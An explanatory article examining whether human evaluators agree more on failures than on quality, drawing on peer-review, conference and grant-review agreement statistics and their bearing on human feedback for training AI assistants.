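# Are Human Evaluators More Reliable at Spotting Failures than at Ranking Quality?

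## What does it mean to compare failure spotting with quality ranking?

Inter-rater agreement is how often people who judge the same item independently give the same judgement. Journals depend on it when they send a manuscript to two referees, as do schools that use examiners, hospitals that use radiologists and AI companies that pay people to judge a model's answers. Researchers have measured it since the 1950s and have often found it disappointingly low. Some have concluded that people agree more readily on what is bad than on what is good, and it seems to follow that anyone who relies on human judgement should ask people to find faults rather than rank quality.

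Several researchers have claimed, in similar terms, that evaluators are more reliable at spotting failures than at ranking quality. Cicchetti (1991), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, wrote that grant referees agree "much more about what is unworthy of support" than about which proposals have scientific merit. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, had annotators score answers from language models and concluded that the annotators "commonly agree on identifying poor responses" but often differ over good ones. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, concluded that reviewing at the 2014 NeurIPS machine-learning conference was good for identifying poor papers but poor for identifying good ones.

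The claim that human evaluators are more reliable at spotting failures is not trivially true, since one study found the opposite. In *Answer Interaction in Non-factoid Question Answering Systems* (2019), crowd workers highlighted the words that made an answer good or bad. For good answers, more than half of the pairs of highlights agreed completely, counting those where one highlight fell inside the other. Workers disagreed more about what made an answer bad.

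The question now matters a great deal because developers use human comparisons to train AI assistants. They show a person two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better; the choice is a preference label. They use many of these labels to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the ones people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Random disagreements partly cancel out over many labels, but a mistake that most labellers share carries over into the scores. The reward model can also add distortions. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that features such as wordiness and excessive agreement with the user correlated at +0.36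 with the preferences of trained models and at −0.12 with those of people.

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, proposes asking labellers "what is wrong?" instead of "which is better?". Cheng argues that no finite set of comparisons can fully specify a preference, because the better answer, including its length and tone, depends on who is asking, what they already know and what they intend to do. Faults don't vary in this way, since calling Paris the capital of Germany is wrong whoever asks. Each prohibition permanently rules out some answers, and after enough prohibitions the remaining answers are roughly acceptable. Cheng exempts helpfulness, creativity and tone from the scheme. The paper contains no new experiments, and Cheng mentions only in passing that fault labels may also be less noisy than preferences, without basing the argument on it. In practice the scheme depends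 a good deal on this, since a list of prohibitions is only as good as people's ability to find the faults and agree on them.

### Four tasks under one name

"Spotting failures" covers several activities. In a short school essay on the outbreak of the First World War, for example, a pupil might date the assassination at Sarajevo to June 1915, a year late, and contradict the opening paragraph in the last one. The same essay might have lively prose.

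A teacher asked to mark whatever is wrong with the essay is doing *fault finding*, which means searching an item unaided and listing its faults without being told how many to list. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, Van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) define errors in machine-written text as countable instances of things that went wrong, and they separate identifying an error from categorising it. The separation matters here because two teachers with the same opinions about history can still produce different lists if one of them missed the wrong date. *Recall* is the share of the faults present that a rater finds, so a teacher who catches the contradiction but misses the date has a recall of one half.

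Now a colleague underlines "June 1915" and asks whether it is wrong. This is *fault confirmation*: the teacher no longer has to search for the error and needs only to know the date or look it up. Cheng's sentence about Paris is another example, because someone has already separated the error from its surrounding text. Confirmation is not always this simple. Van Miltenburg and colleagues note that formal wording is not an error in itself but becomes one when the text was meant to be informal. This counts against Cheng's view that the validity of a negative constraint does not change with context.

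A *pass or fail verdict* is one judgement on whether the whole item is acceptable, and it requires a threshold and some weighing of faults against each other. Two teachers who list the same faults in an essay can reach different verdicts because one thinks a wrong year is trivial. Two others can both fail it because of different faults. Verdicts of "good" can also depend on a search for faults. The coders in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) classed an AI answer as clearly good if they could not identify any reasonable criticism of it.

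*Merit rating* means scoring overall quality on a scale, for instance 14 out of 20, and *merit ranking* means putting two or more essays in order. If one teacher always gives two points less than another, their ratings never match, but they rank the essays in the same order. A preference label is a merit ranking of two items.

Cicchetti's sentence is about referees' overall judgements of proposals, and Son and colleagues' sentence is about the low end of a five-point merit scale. Neither is evidence of whether two people would pick out the same fault, so both could be right and the advice to collect faults could still be bad.

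### Agreement, self-consistency and accuracy

Raters can also disagree with themselves. Medical researchers measure this by giving the same person the same cases twice. *Inter- and intraobserver agreement of three classification systems for lateral clavicle fractures* used this method for breaks of the outer collarbone. If a teacher gives the same essay 14 in March and 11 in May, no single mark from a colleague can match both, so inconsistency within raters limits the agreement between them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) raises the possibility that some of the variation in feedback on AI answers comes from such inconsistency.

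A judgement is accurate if it is true, whether or not raters agree on it. Checking accuracy therefore requires a standard outside the raters. Researchers can look up the date of the assassination in a reference book, but they have no such source for whether the essay deserves 14 or 12. As a result, they can often check fault judgements for accuracy but merit judgements only for agreement, and they can learn little from comparing an accuracy figure with an agreement figure.

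Suppose the pupil also writes, correctly, that Italy was an ally of Germany and Austria-Hungary in July 1914. Two teachers remember that Italy fought on the other side, which it did from 1915, and both mark the sentence as an error. They agree perfectly, but they are both wrong. Artstein and Poesio warn more generally in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* that two observers of an event may share the same prejudice.

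Shared shortcuts, like shared prejudices, raise agreement among annotators while lowering their accuracy. According to *Human feedback is not gold standard*, annotators look for ways to make the task easier, so they rely more on surface properties like fluency than on facts that take effort to check. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, describes a version of the problem in which the raters do nothing wrong. Some tests of AI agents use simulated customers that misrepresent how speakers of certain dialects fare. Even if raters agree perfectly when scoring those conversations, their scores will reflect that distortion.

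### How to measure agreement

*Percent agreement* is the percentage of items on which two raters give the same judgement. Artstein and Poesio illustrate it with two coders who sort 100 utterances from a dialogue into statements and requests for information.

| | Coder A: statement | Coder A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **Coder B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
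| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The coders agree on 20 statements and 50 requests, so percent agreement is 70%. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance. Coder A uses "statement" 30% of the time and coder B 40%, so if both had labelled at random at those rates, they would have agreed on "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of the items and on "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, a total of 54%.

*Cohen's kappa* is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the raters achieved:

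κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here the coefficient is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.16 / 0.46, or about .35. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number. The result depends on how one defines chance. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions. In the simplest, each rater tosses a fair coin, which puts chance agreement at 50% and raises the coefficient for the same table to .40.

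The claim about good and bad work concerns separate categories, but a single kappa for the whole table averages over them. Cicchetti stresses that this average can hide large differences between categories. *Category-specific agreement* is the share of ratings in one category that the other rater matched. The coders used "statement" 70 times between them, and 40 of those uses match, or 57%. For "request", 100 out of 130 match, or 77%. The coders seem to have been better at recognising requests.

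The coders were no more reliable on requests than on statements. Random labelling at the same rates would have produced 34% agreement on statements and 65% on requests, and each observed figure covers the same share of the distance from there to 100%. That share is .35, the value of kappa. With two categories the shares are always equal, because an item that one coder calls a statement and the other a request is a disagreement about both categories. The more common category always has the higher raw figure. So when "accept" and "reject" are the only options, higher raw agreement on "reject" shows only that the raters rejected more often than they accepted. With three or more categories, reliability can still differ between categories after the correction for chance.

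Scores on a scale need other measures, such as the *intraclass correlation*, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items and not from the raters or from noise. Suppose real differences between essays contribute 6 units of variance to a set of marks, while noise and differences in teachers' strictness together contribute 4. The intraclass correlation for a single teacher's mark is then 6 / 10 = .60. Averaging two teachers' marks halves the unwanted variance to 2, which raises the correlation to 6 / 8 = .75. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes versions for single and for averaged ratings, and versions that do or do not penalise a rater for being uniformly strict. Intraclass correlations reported in two studies may therefore measure different things.

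*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and it can count marks of 14 and 15 as a smaller disagreement than marks of 14 and 6.

### Why the numbers do not transfer

James cautions that agreement scores are not always comparable across measures, so comparing a kappa for fault judgements in radiology with an intraclass correlation for merit in grant review may not show which judgement is more reliable. One problem is that chance agreement depends on the number of categories. Two raters guessing evenly agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three.

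The *base rate*, how common a category or fault is among the items, matters at least as much. Artstein and Poesio discuss a case in which 95% of utterances are statements. Chance agreement is then 90.5%, so 90% agreement is worse than guessing. In *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026), the label "the drift" has 94% agreement and a kappa of .32, while the label "none" has 93% agreement and a kappa of .85.

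At the extreme, when one rater gives every item the same label, kappa stops being informative. For a table with two categories, its numerator is 2(ad − bc), where a and d count the agreements and b and c the disagreements, in the notation of *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*. A rater who uses only one label leaves a row or a column of the table empty, so both products are zero and so is kappa, even if the two raters agreed on 99 of 100 items. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports such zeros next to high raw agreement, and adds Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that holds up better when one label dominates. However, a researcher who can choose the coefficient has some choice over the finding.

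The same thing happens with scales. Three annotators in *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) scored 100 AI answers from 1 to 5 on three qualities. Alpha was .50 for relevance to the question and .60 for the quality of the retrieved sources, but .01 for faithfulness to those sources. Nearly every answer was faithful, with an average score of 4.78, so there was hardly any variation to agree about. The low alpha therefore doesn't show that people can't tell when an answer departs from its sources. In the essay example, too, a batch of uniformly good essays might cut the variance between essays from 6 to 1. The intraclass correlation would then fall from .60 to .20, even if the teachers were as careful as before.

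Changing the rating scale can change the result even when the tasks stay the same. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the choice among three scales substantially changed the intraclass correlation between human and AI ratings. Many studies also give no usable number. Of 55 papers on the evaluation of AI agents that Caban selected for a survey, 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic.

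### What a fair test needs

A fair test changes the question and as little else as possible. The same raters judge the same items on comparable scales, and the analysis corrects for chance. For example, ten teachers might read the same hundred essays and answer yes or no, on one occasion to whether each contains a serious factual error, and on another to whether it belongs in the better half of the set. If about half the essays contain an error, the base rates match as well, and a kappa of .7 for errors against .4 for quality would be evidence that raters are more reliable at spotting failures. If the teachers or essays differed between the two tasks, the gap might instead reflect the teachers' training or an easier set of essays. The two sittings should be some time apart, because a teacher who has just found a serious error will remember it when judging quality.

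Kappa is poorly suited to fault finding because it needs a count of the cases in which both raters said no, and an essay has no definite number of places where a fault could have occurred but didn't. Researchers usually measure overlap instead. If one teacher marks eight passages and another marks six, and four of these are the same, the overlap is 2 × 4 / (8 + 6), or .57. This is a category-specific agreement with no correction for chance. Researchers can also measure accuracy by planting known faults in the essays and counting how many each teacher finds.

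## Do journal and conference referees agree more on rejection than on acceptance?

Journals routinely produce data on this question, because two referees usually read each manuscript independently and each advises the editor to accept or reject it. The referees agree rather little. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies of 19,443 manuscripts and found a mean intraclass correlation of .34 and a mean kappa of .17. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, and the intraclass correlation fell to .23 in a model that gave those studies more weight.

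### Cicchetti's comparison

Cicchetti suspected that averages like these hide a difference between good and bad manuscripts, so he grouped the recommendations at four journals into acceptance ("accept" or "accept subject to revision") and rejection ("resubmit" or "reject"). The largest set came from the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, where pairs of referees had read 1,319 manuscripts. When one referee recommended acceptance, the other agreed 44% of the time, compared with 70% when one recommended rejection. Agreement was also higher on rejection at the other three journals, by 12 to 26 percentage points.

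The grant data covered 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation in chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics. Two separate sets of reviewers had rated each proposal on a scale from 10 to 50. Cicchetti counted an average rating of 40 or more as high, because the foundation funded 92% of applicants at that level and turned down 86% of those below it. The two sets of reviewers agreed on 54% of the high ratings and 76% of the low ones.

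Cicchetti found further support in two small experiments that sent old manuscripts through review again. Peters and Ceci took 12 articles that prestigious psychology journals had already published and resubmitted them under invented names and institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. Smigel and Ross resubmitted eight manuscripts that the journal *Social Problems* had rejected, and both referees turned down seven of them again. Cicchetti took this as a sign that referees find it easier to agree on rejection. But the rejection rate was nearly nine in ten in both experiments, whether an earlier editor had accepted the manuscripts or not. Referees who reject almost everything and can't tell the two kinds apart would produce the same result. (The invented institutions in Peters and Ceci's experiment were also much less prestigious than the real ones, which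 may account for some of the rejections.)

### What chance alone predicts

In a commentary printed with Cicchetti's article, Demorest asked how large the gap would be if referees agreed only by chance. At the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, 35% of recommendations were favourable. Suppose the second referee recommends acceptance at random 35% of the time. This referee will match 35% of the first referee's acceptances and 65% of the rejections, a gap of 30 points, which is more than the 26 points Cicchetti observed.

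Demorest then corrected each figure for chance in the usual way:

acceptance: (.44 − .35) / (1 − .35) = .14

rejection: (.70 − .65) / (1 − .65) = .14

With only two categories every split counts against both, so the corrected values must be equal, and the proof is short. Let *a* be the number of manuscripts that both referees accept, *d* the number that both reject, and *b* and *c* the numbers on which they split one way or the other. The referees use "accept" 2*a* + *b* + *c* times in all, and *b* + *c* of those uses go unmatched. By chance, *b*′ + *c*′ of them would go unmatched, out of the same total, since the correction assumes that each referee accepts as often as before. Kappa is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, so the totals cancel:

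κ = 1 − (*b* + *c*) / (*b*′ + *c*′)

If we start from "reject", the total becomes 2*d* + *b* + *c*, which also cancels and leaves the same formula. For the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, the formula gives 1 − 516/600, or .14.

Wasserman, another commentator, made the same point about Cicchetti's grant data with a thought experiment. Suppose two reviewers rate the 150 proposals without reading them, each drawing a ball for every proposal from their own bucket of 52 white balls for "high" and 98 black balls for "low". On average they would agree on 18 high ratings and 64 low ones. The real reviewers agreed on 28 and 74, ten more of each. In percentages, reading the proposals improved agreement by 19 points for high ratings and 11 for low ones, so anyone who trusted raw percentages could argue that reviewers are better at recognising good proposals.

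Wasserman had a practical reason to object to Cicchetti's conclusion, which would have given funders an excuse to leave their review systems unchanged. Research money is always short, so a funder who believes that reviewers reliably exclude bad proposals can accept an unreliable choice among the good ones.

### More than two recommendations

Cicchetti conceded that Demorest and Wasserman "are both right" about two categories. But corrected agreement can differ between categories when there are three or more, and Cicchetti answered with data from a medical journal whose referees had six options. The agreement figures count recommendations one step apart as 0.8 agreement, two steps apart as 0.6, and so on.

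| Recommendation | Corrected for chance | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Share of all recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept as excellent | .29 | 53% | 34% | 5% |
| Accept as is | .27 | 65% | 53% | 7% |
| Accept after revision | .33 | 78% | 68% | 21% |
| Resubmit | .12 | 78% | 75% | 24% |
| Send to a specialty journal | .08 | 74% | 72% | 10% |
| Reject | .44 | 81% | 66% | 33% |

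"Reject" has the highest corrected agreement, but "resubmit" and "send to a specialty journal", which are also unfavourable, have the lowest. Pooling the categories by the method that produces the journal's overall value of .30 gives about .3 for the three acceptance grades and about the same for the three unfavourable recommendations. So these referees weren't better at unfavourable judgements in general; at most, they were good at recognising manuscripts that deserved outright rejection.

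Demorest gave a counterexample from *American Psychologist*, where referees chose among five recommendations. Raw agreement was 76% for "reject" and 56% for "accept as is", but referees chose "reject" half the time and "accept as is" a tenth of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was .52 and .51. The highest corrected value, .62, was for "reject and recommend resubmission after revision", and the lowest, .21, was for "accept with minor revisions". The sample was only 87 manuscripts, so the .21 is based on about 15 recommendations.

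Cicchetti also proposed that, to be useful, agreement should reach 70% before correction for chance and .40 after it. In both tables, only "reject" meets this standard. But the 70% requirement is much easier to meet for common categories. At *American Psychologist*, chance agreement is 50% for "reject" and 10% for "accept as is", so "reject" reaches 70% with a corrected value of .40, while "accept as is" would need .67.

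### Journals that accept most papers

If the gap comes from base rates, it should reverse wherever referees mostly recommend acceptance. Demorest predicted this reversal from the arithmetic. Cicchetti had already raised the possibility for a different reason, a conjecture that journals such as *Physical Review*, which accepted between 73% and 81% of submissions, followed the rule "when in doubt, accept". In *Peer review* (1996), Cicchetti reported that referees at a major chemistry journal with an acceptance rate above 70% did agree significantly more on acceptance than on rejection.

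*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* (Baethge, Franklin and Mertens, 2013) found an even larger reversal at *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*. The journal's editors reject about 40% of submissions before review, and its referees rarely recommend rejecting the rest.

| | Favourable judgements | Agreement on favourable | Agreement on unfavourable | Corrected for chance |
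|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* | 35% | 44% | 70% | .14 |
| Medical specialty journal | 33% | 50% | 76% | .26 |
| *Developmental Review* | 35% | 52% | 74% | .27 |
| *American Psychologist* | 39% | 66% | 78% | .45 |
| National Science Foundation grants | 35% | 54% | 76% | .29 |
| *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International* | 81% | 84% | 31% | .16 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same corrected agreement but gaps in opposite directions. Baethge and colleagues consider agreement among their referees substantial. They regard kappa as misleading when one category dominates and prefer Gwet's AC1, which gives .63 for their journal. But their argument is about the overall level of agreement, and AC1 also doesn't support the claim that referees agree more on rejection. Even Cicchetti, in his review of the evidence, mentions American Heart Association grant reviewers who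 agreed most on the proposals with the top grades and least on those with the lowest.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees, each with its own reviewers and an area chair who recommended a decision. Programme chairs Cortes and Lawrence ran the 2014 experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the 2021 results.

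| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Agreement on acceptance | 51% | 49% |
| Agreement on rejection | 82% | 85% |
| Kappa | .33 | .35 |

The 2014 result alarmed many researchers because it meant that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, though it would have upheld more than four fifths of the rejections. The conference rejects about three quarters of its submissions, so two committees that chose at random would also agree on about three quarters of their rejections and a quarter of their acceptances. The higher agreement on rejections therefore does not by itself show that the committees could recognize bad papers.

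The 580 papers that neither committee accepted in 2021 include 118 whose authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Beygelzimer and colleagues count these withdrawals as agreements. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) excludes them, which raises the share of papers with conflicting decisions from 23.0% to 26.6% and lowers kappa to about .31.

Cortes and Lawrence traced the inconsistency to individual reviewers. They fitted a model that splits each 2014 score into three parts: a quality that all reviewers see alike, the reviewer's general strictness, and an opinion particular to that reviewer and paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27, so after allowing for strictness, about half the variation in scores was personal opinion. They then simulated two committees reviewing the same papers, with three reviewers per paper and personal opinion varying as much for good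 papers as for bad ones. The second committee accepted only about 63% of the papers the first had accepted. The real experiment's figure was lower, at 51%, but with so few accepted papers the two figures are compatible. Agreement on acceptance can therefore be low even if reviewers judge good papers as reliably as bad ones.

After the 2021 experiment, the area chairs and their supervisors could read the other committee's reviews of papers on which the decisions had differed. In 48% of their survey answers they called the paper borderline and saw no real disagreement. In 45% they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7% they sided with the other committee. In some cases one committee had found a wrong proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed. In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that only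 about a third of one committee's criticisms also came up in the other's reviews. The programme chairs had promised to accept any paper that one committee accepted, unless it had a "fatal flaw", and they rejected four papers on that ground. In two other cases both committees by then knew of the flaw but disagreed about whether it was fatal.

No conference seems to have repeated the experiment on this scale since, but researchers have used public review scores to estimate what a repetition would show. Huang studied 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to ICLR, another large machine-learning conference. He used a model to separate each paper's quality from the noise in its reviews, then simulated two committees per paper. The committees disagreed on 20–25% of papers. With four reviewers on each committee, the second rejected between 23% and 40% of the papers that the first had accepted,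 depending on the year. There was no clear trend over the nine years. These estimates are probably somewhat low, because the same method with four reviewers predicts conflicting decisions on 21.9% of papers for NeurIPS 2021, where the actual figure was 26.6%.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that independent reviewers ranked pairs of papers from the same conference in the same order of merit 61% of the time. Chance alone would give 50%, so agreement corrected for chance is .22. Agreement is low partly because different reviewers scored the two papers in a pair, and some reviewers are stricter than others.

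### The best and the worst papers

Testing whether committees recognise very bad papers better than very good ones requires moving the cut-off between acceptance and rejection. Beygelzimer and colleagues did this using the area chairs' more detailed recommendations. These separate the few accepted papers chosen for talks ("orals" and "spotlights") from those given posters, and also mark decisions that could go either way. At each cut-off, the researchers calculated how far disagreement fell below that of two committees accepting at random. When both committees accept about equally often, this improvement on chance is the same as kappa.

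| Papers that count as accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers that the other committee would reject | Kappa | Kappa expected from equal skill at every level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orals and spotlights only | 3.1% | 88.8% | .08 | .23 |
| All accepted papers except borderline posters | 16.0% | 63.2% | .25 | .34 |
| All accepted papers | 22.7% | 50.6% | .35 | .37 |
| All accepted papers and borderline rejections | 34.4% | 42.7% | .35 | .39 |

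The committees did only 8% better than chance at picking out the best papers, but kappa falls towards both extremes even when raters are equally good throughout. The low figure therefore doesn't by itself show that they judged the best papers less accurately than the rest. Suppose each committee perceives a paper's quality with some error, and the error is as large for good papers as for bad ones. Far more papers lie just below the top 3% than inside it, so many of the papers a committee places there got in through a lucky error. The other committee won't make the same error, so it places most of those papers lower. The same thing happens at the bottom with unlucky errors.

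The last column of the table shows the size of this effect, assuming bell-shaped scores that correlate at .59 between the two committees, as the final scores did in 2021. Kappa is then .40 if the committees select the better half of the papers, and .23 if they select only the top 3.1% or only the worst 3.1%. A study that compared rejection of the worst third with selection of the best twentieth would therefore find better agreement on rejection, even if the referees were equally good at identifying the best and worst papers.

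This affects Cicchetti's six-category table too. The medical journal's form divided acceptance into three grades, which received 5%, 7% and 21% of the recommendations, but it had only one category for outright rejection, which received 33%. Equally skilled referees would tend to agree more on rejection, the large category at one end of the scale, than on the small acceptance grade at the other. They would also agree less on the grades in between, because an error in either direction takes a manuscript out of a middle grade. The form's design may explain much of the .44 for "reject".

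The two NeurIPS committees still agreed less on the best papers than the equal-skill column would suggest. They chose 29 and 25 papers for talks and had 3 in common, compared with about 7 expected under equal skill. This might mean that judgement is worse near the top, but the numbers are small, and the chairs also considered whether a talk would interest a broad audience. More importantly, all four cut-offs separate good papers from better or average ones, and none isolates the worst. The claim about failures needs evidence that committees agree more on the bottom tenth of papers than on the top tenth.

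The same experiment included one judgement that was purely about faults. Reviewers could flag a paper for possible ethical problems, and the two committees flagged 23 and 22 of the 882 papers, with only 3 in common. Raw agreement is 96%, but chance agreement is 95%, so kappa is about .11. Kappa was about as low for outstanding papers (orals and spotlights), which were about as rare as flagged ones. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to reviewers being unsure what to flag.

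### Scores and citations

Cortes and Lawrence also compared the 2014 scores with each paper's citation count seven years later. The correlation was .05 among the 414 accepted papers, with a standard error of .05, and .22 among 680 rejected papers they could trace, with a standard error of .04. They concluded from this difference that the reviewers identified poor papers better than good ones. Unlike the agreement figures, these correlations are evidence about accuracy, to the extent that citations measure quality.

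Some of the difference arises because accepted papers have a narrower range of scores, which lowers the correlation. They occupy roughly the top quarter, and if scores follow a bell curve, their scores vary only about two thirds as much as those of rejected papers. If scores predicted citations equally well at every level, a correlation of .22 among rejected papers would imply one of about .15 among accepted papers. The actual .05 is about two standard errors lower, so Cortes and Lawrence's conclusion may still be partly right.

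Publication itself may explain the remainder. All the accepted papers appeared at the same conference, while the rejected ones appeared at other leading conferences, in lesser outlets or nowhere. If the rejected papers with higher scores found better outlets, that would also have raised their citations. Cortes and Lawrence also couldn't trace 584 of the rejected papers. The reviewers did miss some successes, since the most cited rejected paper has more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

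Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their scores for overall quality did. Confidence correlated with citations at .25, and answers to a yes-or-no question about potential for major impact correlated at .16. Cortes and Lawrence think that confidence may reflect how clearly a paper is written.

### Soundness and importance

Someone who accepts all this might still expect referees to agree better on whether a study is sound than on whether it matters. Checking the methods is largely a search for faults, while importance is a matter of merit. Thelwall and Hołyst (2023), in *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality in theoretical papers?*, collected intraclass correlations from journals that ask referees about both. Six of them asked comparable questions:

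| Journal | Research design or methods | Importance or contribution |
|---|---|---|
| *Social Work Research* | .40 | .18 |
| *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* | .33 | .23 |
| *South African Journal of Psychology* | .33 | .28 |
| *Journal of Counseling Psychology* | .28 | .28 |
| *Canadian Journal of Behavioural Science* | .27 | .16 |
| *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* | .19 | .28 |

Referee agreement averages .30 for design and .23 for importance, a small advantage for soundness that isn't consistent. At *Atmospheric Chemistry and Physics*, referees agreed a little less on methods and results (.27) than on significance (.33).

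Thelwall and Hołyst made their own comparison of referees' scores, using theoretical papers submitted to the online journal *SciPost Physics*. They expected conditions there to be nearly ideal, because a specialist can follow every part of a mathematical argument. About 500 papers had scores from two referees on a six-point scale. The intraclass correlations were .40 for validity, .39 for significance and .36 for originality, differences well within the margin of error. In reviews of papers on which referees had disagreed, Thelwall and Hołyst found that some low validity scores came from referees who rejected one of the paper's assumptions.

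Such disagreements need not be mistakes. *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review* (2022) argues that competent reviewers can legitimately differ over how to interpret and apply a criterion, and that researchers who treat low agreement as a failure of peer review overlook this. Editors may also choose two referees because they have different expertise.

A difference in raw agreement can again disappear after correction for chance. Reviewers for ACL (2023), a large conference on language technology, scored each paper separately for soundness and for how exciting they found it. Raw agreement was considerably higher for soundness, but Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was about .3 for both.

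In a 1977 experiment that Cicchetti describes, Mahoney sent 75 referees manuscripts with the same introduction and methods section but with different results, or with none. The referees expected to agree with each other at around .7 on each criterion, but on methodology they agreed at only .03. Because the methods were identical in every manuscript, even perfect judges would have scored close to zero, so the low figure doesn't show that referees can't judge methods. It is more troubling that referees usually recommended acceptance when the results were positive and rejection or major revision when they were negative, and that their ratings of the methods correlated at .94 with their opinion on whether to publish. This suggests that many of them reached an overall verdict first and then graded the methods to fit.

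Agreement can be much higher when the questions are narrow. Thelwall and Hołyst describe a study by Oxman and colleagues in which nine judges assessed 36 review articles in the health sciences. The intraclass correlation was .87 for whether an article reported its search methods and .68 for whether its authors had avoided bias in selecting studies, but only .40 for whether the data supported the conclusions. It was .71 for overall scientific quality, higher than for several of the specific questions. Referees for *Social Work Research* showed no agreement (−.02) even on the narrow question of whether a manuscript's statistics were correct.

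## Do grant reviewers agree more on weak proposals than on strong ones?

Grant reviewers usually score each proposal numerically, so researchers can check both whether two reviewers' scores fall on the same side of a funding line and how far apart the scores are. These two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, analysed 725 biomedical applications that two specialists had scored independently, from 1.0 for the best to 5.0 for the worst. The funder had no fixed cut-off, so the researchers counted an application as fundable if its average score was below 2.0.

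| | Fundable (top 15%) | Unfundable (bottom 85%) |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers on the same side of the line | 33–35% | 81–82% |
| Average gap between the two scores | 0.57–0.66 | 0.95–1.09 |

The ranges cover pairs of reviewers with more and less expertise in the subject. Experts gave harsher scores but agreed no better than less expert reviewers did on which applications deserved money.

Base rates explain nearly all of the pattern in the first row, which Gallo and colleagues considered broadly consistent with earlier findings that reviewers agree more readily on weaknesses. Out of 100 applications, the percentages work out to about 5 that both reviewers scored as fundable, 69 that both scored as unfundable and 26 on which they split. Reviewers therefore gave a fundable score about 18% of the time. Chance alone would produce 18% agreement on fundable scores and 82% on unfundable ones.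 The actual figures were about 28% and 84%, with a kappa of only .13.

The results in the second row depend on where the line falls and where the scale ends. Scores of 2.5 and 4.5 are two points apart but both put an application below the line, while scores of 1.6 and 2.1 are only half a point apart but fall on opposite sides. The scale also stops at 1.0, so two scores that average 1.5 can be at most one point apart, while two that average 3.0 can be as far apart as 1.0 and 5.0. Reviewers can therefore agree more on the verdict for weak applications and less on the score, even if they judge weak and strong applications equally well.

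Where reviewers seldom reject proposals, the pattern reverses and they agree more on favorable verdicts than on unfavorable ones, as at journals that accept most papers. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial at a Norwegian health foundation whose reviewers first decided whether a proposal was eligible and then scored its merit out of ten. In 2,398 pairs of reviews, both reviewers answered "eligible" 2,038 times and "ineligible" 43 times, and they disagreed 317 times. When one reviewer answered "eligible", the other agreed 93% of the time, compared with 21% for "ineligible". Kappa was .14, almost the same as in Gallo's data.

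The same reviewers in this trial also gave both pass or fail verdicts on eligibility and ratings of merit. Among proposals that both reviewers passed, the intraclass correlation of the merit scores was .16 to .25 for a single reviewer, depending on the group and year. The eligibility verdicts were no more reliable than the merit scores, but the comparison is rough because few proposals were ineligible, which lowers kappa, and the merit scores exclude proposals that either reviewer failed.

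### Do scores vary more for weak proposals?

Two large studies of the European Union's Marie Curie research grants found that reviewers agree more on strong proposals than on weak ones. Three reviewers score each of these proposals from 0 to 100. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found among 24,897 proposals that disagreement grew as scores fell, and they contrasted this with Cicchetti's conclusion that reviewers agree more on weak proposals. Pina, Buljan and colleagues (2021), in *A retrospective analysis of the peer review*, sorted 50,727 later proposals by agreement. The final score averaged 85.1 where all three scores were within 10 points of each other, and 70.3 where every pair of scores was more than 10 points apart.

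But disagreement can produce a low average. Most of these proposals score around 80, so a dissenting reviewer's score can fall much further below the others than it can rise above them. If two reviewers give 85 and a third gives 55, the average drops to 75 and the proposal looks like a weak one that divided its reviewers, though it might equally be a strong one that a single reviewer disliked.

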